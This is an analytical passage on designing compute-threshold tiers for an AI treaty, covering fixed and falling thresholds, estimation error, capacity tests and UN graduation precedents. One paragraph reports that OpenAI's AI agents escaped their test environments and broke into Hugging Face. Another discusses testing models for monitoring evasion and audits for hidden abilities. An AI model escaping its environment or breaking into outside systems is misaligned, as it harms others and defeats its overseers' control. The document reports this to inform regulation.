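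Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes up for about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. It would also bring in more states. By Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Mistral Large, France would be just over the threshold if the treaty attributed the run to it. Checking would take more work, because inspectors could ignore how a state used its chips only below 460 H100-equivalents, instead of 4,600.

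Kumar and Manning forecast that more models will cross fixed compute thresholds each year than the year before. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. They projected the world's total AI compute, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The forecast assumes that developers keep increasing the size of their runs, which Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt.

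Drafters could instead put a schedule of reductions in the treaty:

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

where T₀ is the starting threshold, t is the time in years and g is the expected yearly gain in efficiency. With T₀ at 10²⁶ and g at 6, the threshold is 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The aim is to keep the line at the same level of capability.

The main difficulty is choosing g, the yearly gain in training efficiency. If the treaty assumes a sixfold gain and the true gain is threefold, the threshold will be four times too low after two years, and the heavier duties will apply to states with weaker models than intended. If the true gain is 20-fold, the threshold will be 11 times too high. The treaty body could revise g every year from new measurements, but then governments would argue about the measurements.

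If g is 6, the schedule also reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about two and a half years. Many organisations could afford a run of that size, so the upper tier would no longer be small.

If the threshold falls over time, the treaty should compare each run with the threshold in force when the run took place. Suppose a state hosts a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2027, when T is 10²⁶. A year later T is 1.7 × 10²⁵, and without this rule the formula for M(s, t) would move the state up although nobody there had trained anything new. The rule is equivalent to keeping the threshold fixed and multiplying a run's FLOP by g for every year between the start of the treaty and the run. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2028 would then count as 1.2 × 10²⁶.

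A relative threshold moves with the world's largest run, and it usually moves up. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would capture a steady median of 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. In 2023, when the largest run was Gemini Ultra's, that threshold would have covered about 90 per cent of training compute.

However, one inefficient developer can raise a relative threshold for everyone. If Grok 4 is the largest known run, T is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If someone then trained a mediocre model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, T would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a state that had trained a far better model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below it.

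### A run that starts a test

The treaty could also use run size to decide which models to test for capability, rather than to set a state's tier directly. A state would have to let evaluators test any model whose training run exceeded a low threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The state would move up a tier if the model reached an agreed level of capability, such as that of the leading model on the day the treaty took effect. Such a test would correctly rank o3 above GPT-4.5, whatever their FLOP totals.

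In his proposals for pacing AI development, Kaplan would combine a broad capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would run the tests on unreleased models. He argues that companies are unlikely to deliberately lower their capability scores, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie. But a government that wants to avoid heavier duties has a stronger motive to lower the scores, and doing so for an unreleased model would not hurt sales. Larsen and colleagues suggest a check that could help, in which auditors train a model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

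The treaty body would need to test only the strongest models in lower-tier states, so the number of tests should be manageable. But scores depend on how evaluators run a model, so two rival states would have to agree on the test procedure beforehand. Anthropic, for example, tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes its comparison of the two companies not quite fair.

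Because tests come late, a treaty could keep an automatic threshold at 10²⁶, which can be applied before or during a run, and use tests only for runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

### Which rules catch a late follower?

Suppose that in January 2027 a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a developer in a lower-tier state reaches it two years later. The world's largest run starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fivefold a year. The table shows whether each rule would catch the developer's run, depending on how fast efficiency improves. In the last row, "caught" means that the run would lead to a test.

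| Rule | Threshold in January 2029 | Follower needs 1.1 × 10²⁵ (3-fold gain) | Follower needs 2.8 × 10²⁴ (6-fold) | Follower needs 2.5 × 10²³ (20-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fixed at 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Falling sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Caught | Just caught | Missed |
| A tenth of the largest run | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Missed | Missed | Missed |
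| Test above 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Caught | Caught | Missed |

No rule in the table catches the follower at a 20-fold yearly gain, the rate MIRI's author expected for developers who are catching up. Nor would any of the rules reliably identify a state that got the capability by downloading open weights or distilling another model. A follower only one year behind is easier to catch, because at a sixfold yearly gain it would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the fixed threshold of 10²⁵.

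The relative threshold does worst here, and would miss every follower in the table even if the largest run stopped growing at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It does better when a leading state trains its models efficiently. A state that hosted a frontier model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2027 would be above a relative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ but below a fixed one of 10²⁶.

Whether missing the late follower is a mistake depends on why the treaty has tiers. If the upper tier is for states that might be first to build something unprecedented, a relative threshold correctly leaves out a country two years behind. Other dangers don't depend on being first. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders will have fixed many of those by 2028, so a model of the same strength may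 do less harm then. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would probably be almost as dangerous two years later, and a treaty meant to address that danger would need a falling threshold or a test.

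## Is one run enough evidence to classify a whole state?

A state's score, M(s, t), is a maximum, so it depends only on the state's largest training run. A single company often decides to do that run, but the resulting tier binds the government for years. Even with perfect records of the run, a treaty body could misjudge what the state can do.

### A buyer and a builder

Suppose a treaty sets the threshold T at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies it to two invented states. The first, the buyer, wants a national model and pays a foreign company to train one. The company uses 40,000 H100-equivalents in a local data centre for 100 days. In 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation, the run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The computing costs about $190 million at $2 per chip-hour. When the run ends, the company's engineers go home and the data centre goes back to serving customers.

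The builder has several AI developers of its own and 200,000 H100-equivalents. Its developers have completed ten runs of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. If they pooled their chips, they could pass T in about 17 days.

If the treaty attributes runs by location, the buyer moves to the upper tier and the builder stays in the lower one. The upper tier is mainly for states whose companies may soon train something more dangerous, and the builder fits that description much better than the buyer, although the buyer does need to protect the model's weights from theft.

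### Why a maximum magnifies errors

When the treaty body relies on outside estimates of training runs, the largest estimate tends to be too high, and this bias grows with the number of runs.

Suppose outsiders estimate each of the builder's ten runs separately. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. About two thirds of the estimates then fall between half and twice the true figure. The chance that a run of C FLOP appears to exceed T is

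p = 1 − Φ(ln(T / C) / σ)

where σ is ln 2 and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For a run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, p is about 30 per cent. If a state has n such runs, the chance that at least one appears to exceed T is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten runs, this is about 97 per cent. The highest of the ten estimates would typically be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost three times the size of the largest actual run.

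The buyer has only one run, and its estimate has about a 60 per cent chance of exceeding T. The builder, which never crossed the threshold, is therefore more likely than the buyer to look as if it had. That mistake would put the builder in the upper tier, where some might think it belongs, but its government could produce its developers' records, win the appeal and return to the lower tier.

The table shows how the chance of at least one false crossing depends on the number of runs and the size of the error. Every run uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

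| Typical error in one estimate | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 30% | 51% | 84% | 97% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 9% | 17% | 37% | 60% |
| Factor of 1.1 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The problem almost disappears if the error is only ten per cent, but that kind of accuracy requires the developers' own records.

In practice, analysts' errors are partly shared, which lowers these chances. If all ten estimates shared the same error, the chance of a false crossing would fall to 30 per cent. If half the variance in their errors were shared, the chance would be about 76 per cent.

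More runs will probably fall in this uncertain range. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2028 imply roughly 84 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Many will be in states that have already passed T, where a false crossing would not change the state's classification. The others will give the treaty body more chances to misclassify a state.

The treaty body could require a safety margin, but it would have to be large. To keep the builder's risk of being wrongly counted as over the threshold to five per cent, the body would have to ignore every estimate below about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would then miss a state with a true run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP about 85 per cent of the time. The body would do better to treat a high estimate as a reason to ask for records.

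### What the largest run leaves out

Accurate records would not fix the other weakness of a maximum, which is that it takes no account of latent capacity, the computation a state could perform but hasn't put into a single run. If a state has 100,000 idle H100-equivalents and could run them at 35 per cent utilisation, the time it needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP is

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 33 days

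Until somebody starts a run, this state has the same score as one with no chips at all.

Several companies have far more chips than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, used about 615,000, the fewest of the five developers compared. But Grok 4's training run is still the largest known, so ranking these companies by their largest run would put the one with the least compute first. Epoch AI adds that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once.

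Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the United States' advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If both countries have hosted a run above T, they belong to the same tier despite that gap. A leading American developer has a smaller advantage over its Chinese counterpart, about 3.5 to one. Parrack thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to a company's chips. The gap between developers seems more relevant to who will build the next frontier model, and the gap between countries to how many AI systems each could use in its economy or armed forces.

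Most research compute doesn't go into the runs that a largest-run trigger would count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They took each company's spending on research compute from its listing documents and estimated the cost of its final runs, which produced the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The table also includes Denain and Wu's earlier figures for OpenAI. The last two columns are calculated as if all the money went to a single run at $2 per chip-hour, with 16-bit arithmetic and 35 per cent utilisation, the top of the range Denain and Wu use for pretraining.

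| Developer | Research compute spending over a year | Share spent on final runs | One run with the final-run money (FLOP) | One run with all the money (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

If Z.ai were the only developer in a small state, that state's score would be at most about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the company was spending enough on research compute for a run above T. The true score would be lower, because Z.ai split its budget for final training runs among several models.

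These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Companies use their chips less efficiently in experiments than in final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about 12 per cent, which Denain and Wu consider a lower bound.

At the same prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run that moved a country to a higher tier could cost less than 2% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

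Serious incidents can also involve models that a run-size threshold misses. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the incident fell outside regulation because regulation relied on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone. He wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs.

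### What one run does prove

The argument for using the largest run is that a finished run is stronger evidence of capability than owning chips. Finishing one requires the power, data and engineers to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one job for weeks or months. A state with the same chips but no experienced team might need much longer than 33 days.

Companies with the most chips don't always have the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But it judged in May 2026 that Google DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where AI systems program on their own. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, yet was spending heavily to catch up. Both Google and Meta use many of their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and ads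 to show people. The five leading developers together probably had less than half the world's AI compute, so a count of chips would include a lot of hardware that has never trained a frontier model.

A finished run is also in the past, so if two rival governments disagree about whether a run took place, inspectors can look for the answer. The same governments could argue for years about what a state might do with its data centres.

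This argument is much weaker for the buyer. Its run proves that a foreign company's engineers could complete a 100-day run in a local data centre, and that the government could pay for it. Once the contract ends, the state has the weights and perhaps a few local staff who learned something. The builder's developers have completed ten large runs, so they have shown far more of the skill a run is supposed to demonstrate.

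The absence of a large run is weaker evidence than the presence of one. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip much of the experimentation, which would leave final runs a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's figure fits this but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If the idea is right, a latecomer could carry out its first large run with little preparation that anyone could notice.

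### Letting old runs expire

Whatever a run proves about a state, it proves less as the years pass, which is the main argument for a look-back window.

The NPT has no such provision. The treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* ties nuclear-weapon status to a nuclear explosion before 1 January 1967, and nothing a state has done since can change its status. India tested a device in 1974 but could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a nuclear-weapon state that dismantled every warhead would keep its legal status. Amending this rule would require the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. Permanent status would be harder to defend if it were based on a training run, because a run is easier to hide or dispute than a nuclear explosion and the classification could rest on a bad estimate.

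Under a three-year window, the buyer would lose its classification three years after its run unless it hosted another. By then the run would be weak evidence of whether the state was near the frontier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match the buyer's model after three years with about 1/216 of the original computation.

A shorter window also leaves the treaty body fewer runs to misestimate. If the builder's developers do two large runs a year, a five-year window covers ten of them and a two-year window covers four. With errors of a factor of two, the chance of a false crossing falls from 97 per cent to 76 per cent.

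The risk is that a state leaves the upper tier while keeping its chips and staff. Its developers could avoid large runs until the window closed, spend the time on experiments, and then start a much larger run from the lower tier.

### Requiring a second run

A treaty could require two training runs above T before placing a state in the higher tier, which is the same as scoring the state by its second-largest run. A state that had bought one such model would stay in the lower tier until it paid for another.

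Requiring two runs that appear to exceed T, instead of one, would help most in states with few runs. If a state has hosted two runs of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the chance that at least one appears to exceed T is 51 per cent, but the chance that both do is about nine per cent. For the builder, which has ten runs, the chance that two or more appear to exceed T is still 86 per cent.

The drafters would also have to require separate pretraining for the second run, or a small update to the first model could count as a second run.

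A bigger drawback of waiting for a second run is that the first may be the dangerous one. A state could host a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and keep its light duties until it hosted another. The drafters could avoid this by moving a state up after two runs above T or one above 5T.

### Two reviews in a row

The United Nations has long used numerical criteria to move states between groups. Its list of least developed countries had 45 members in 2024, and membership brings trade preferences and other support. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) explains how countries join the list and how they leave it, or "graduate". Every three years, the committee's experts compare countries on income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks.

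| | Joining the list | Leaving the list |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria to meet | All three | Normally two of the three, at stricter thresholds |
| Reviews | One | Two in a row |
| Takes effect | Immediately | Normally after three years of preparation |
| Country's consent | Required | Not required |

The UN deliberately made it harder to leave its list of least developed countries, so that short-term changes don't move countries on and off it. Such changes are common. UN Committee for Development Policy's *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024) implies that 16 countries on the list met the criteria for leaving in 2021, and that three of them no longer did in 2024. UN's *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions* names the three as Angola, Timor-Leste and Zambia. The repeat test wasn't the only reason they stayed on the list, because the committee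 had also put off a decision on Timor-Leste over doubts that its progress would last.

An AI treaty couldn't use the two reviews unchanged. Unlike income, M(s, t) can't fall between reviews, so the second review would always confirm the first. The treaty body would have to either look for a new run above T in each period or use the time between reviews to get better evidence about the same run, for instance by replacing an outside estimate with the developer's records.

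Three years between reviews would also be far too long. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would be 125 times as large by the next review, so the treaty body would have to hold reviews every few months.

The UN is cautious about taking a country off the list because a country that leaves too early loses support it needs. In an AI treaty, the same caution would leave a state with large runs under light duties. The treaty should therefore move states up quickly and down slowly, and it shouldn't let a state veto being moved up.

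The UN committee also uses its judgement. Myanmar met all three criteria for leaving the list in 2024, as it had at the two previous reviews, but the committee deferred a decision because the data didn't yet reflect the damage since the military takeover of 2021. In earlier years, the committee declined to add Cameroon, Congo and Ghana because it saw their difficulties as temporary. A treaty body with the same freedom could decide that the buyer's run was a one-off.

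However, relying on judgement lets politics influence decisions. The committee recommended Tuvalu for graduation in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, but the UN's Economic and Social Council has repeatedly put off considering them, and both were still on the list in 2024. The committee warns that such delays threaten the category's credibility. Rival governments in an AI treaty would probably find exceptions even harder to accept, since each one would look like favouritism.

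### Adding total capacity

None of the repairs so far would move the builder into a higher class, because each still requires a run above T. The treaty could add a test of total capacity. Heim and Koessler similarly recommended that regulators combine compute thresholds with other measures when regulating models.

Let K(s, t) be the number of H100-equivalents in state s at time t, and let K₀ be a capacity threshold of 100,000. The drafters could require a state to pass both the training-run test and the capacity test before it moves up, or to pass at least one. The table applies these two rules and the earlier ones to the buyer, the builder and a former host. The former host hosted one training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP six years ago and has since dismantled its data centres.

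| What puts a state in the upper tier | Buyer | Builder | Former host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any run above T | Upper | Lower | Upper |
| A run above T in the last three years | Upper | Lower | Lower |
| Two runs above T | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| A new run above T in each of two reviews | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| A run above T and capacity above K₀ | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| A run above T in the last three years, or capacity above K₀ | Upper | Upper | Lower |
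| Capacity above K₀ alone | Lower | Upper | Lower |

The last row classifies these three states most sensibly, and it doesn't use run size. But it would also put a state in the upper tier if its 100,000 chips were used only to recommend videos. A finished run helps to rule out that mistake.

Capacity is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A treaty body that counted only legal sales would miss the smuggled chips. China would still be far above K₀ on that count, but an error of a third could put a state with 120,000 chips in the wrong tier.

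However, errors in a total partly cancel. If the builder's chips were spread equally over ten sites, and analysts estimated each site with an independent error of a factor of two, the standard deviation of the estimated total would be about 25 per cent of its average. The estimate would be about 27 per cent too high on average, but the treaty body could correct for that bias. If the treaty body used the maximum instead, it would pick out the site or run with the largest upward error.

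K₀ would need regular revision, as T would. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has been doubling every seven months. A capacity threshold that covers a handful of states today could cover many more within a few years.

A state's total compute has the advantage of not changing when companies in the same country rent chips to each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That gave Anthropic more compute and xAI less, but didn't change the US total.

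### Rules for moving down

If a state moved down as soon as its largest recent run fell below T, small changes in run size could move it back and forth between tiers. A state whose largest run was 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one window and 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the next would move down a tier, though it had barely changed.

The treaty could set lower thresholds for moving a state down a tier than for moving it up. A state might move up after a run above T, but move down only when its largest run of the last three years was below half of T and its capacity was below half of K₀. The buyer, with 40,000 H100-equivalents, would meet the capacity condition immediately and the run condition after three years. If the builder had ever crossed T, it would stay in the upper tier until it got rid of at least three quarters of its chips.

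The weights of old models would still need protection. A state might move to a lower class for other purposes but keep the duty to guard a dangerous model's weights until the developer deleted them or the model was no longer dangerous.

A government that moves up may need time to set up a regulator before it can carry out its new duties. The UN gives countries time to prepare for graduation, and its committee found that Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal each needed five years. That is too long to wait for inspections or the protection of weights. An AI treaty could require those immediately and allow about a year for the other duties, with help from other members.

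### Stopping just below the line

A sharp threshold gives governments and developers a reason to keep runs slightly below it, and they would lose little capability by doing so. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 9.5 × 10²⁵. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the model would lose about 0.04 units of capability, which is less than a month's progress at the recent pace. A government that wanted to avoid years of heavier duties could easily ask or pay the developer to make that cut.

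Once a state has crossed the threshold, the treaty no longer gives it an incentive to limit the size of its training runs, because its next run could be ten times as large without changing its duties.

No public evidence shows that a developer has stopped a run to stay below a legal threshold. If developers did this often, there would be many runs just below the line and few just above it. Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to show such a pattern. With errors of a factor of two, a third of the estimates for a cluster of runs at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below 4.8 × 10²⁵ or above 1.9 × 10²⁶.

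Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and efficiency is a simpler explanation for the low figures than avoidance of the threshold. Many of the models took "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN, whereas a developer dodging the threshold would stop just short of it. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower threshold Anthropic supports to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

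Experience with current laws may be a poor guide to a treaty, though. SB 53 asks a developer for reports and safety plans, while a higher tier could bring foreign inspectors into every large data centre in a country. If capacity above K₀ could also move a state up, the state could no longer avoid the higher tier just by trimming a run. It would have to limit its chips as well, and would lose far more than a month of progress.
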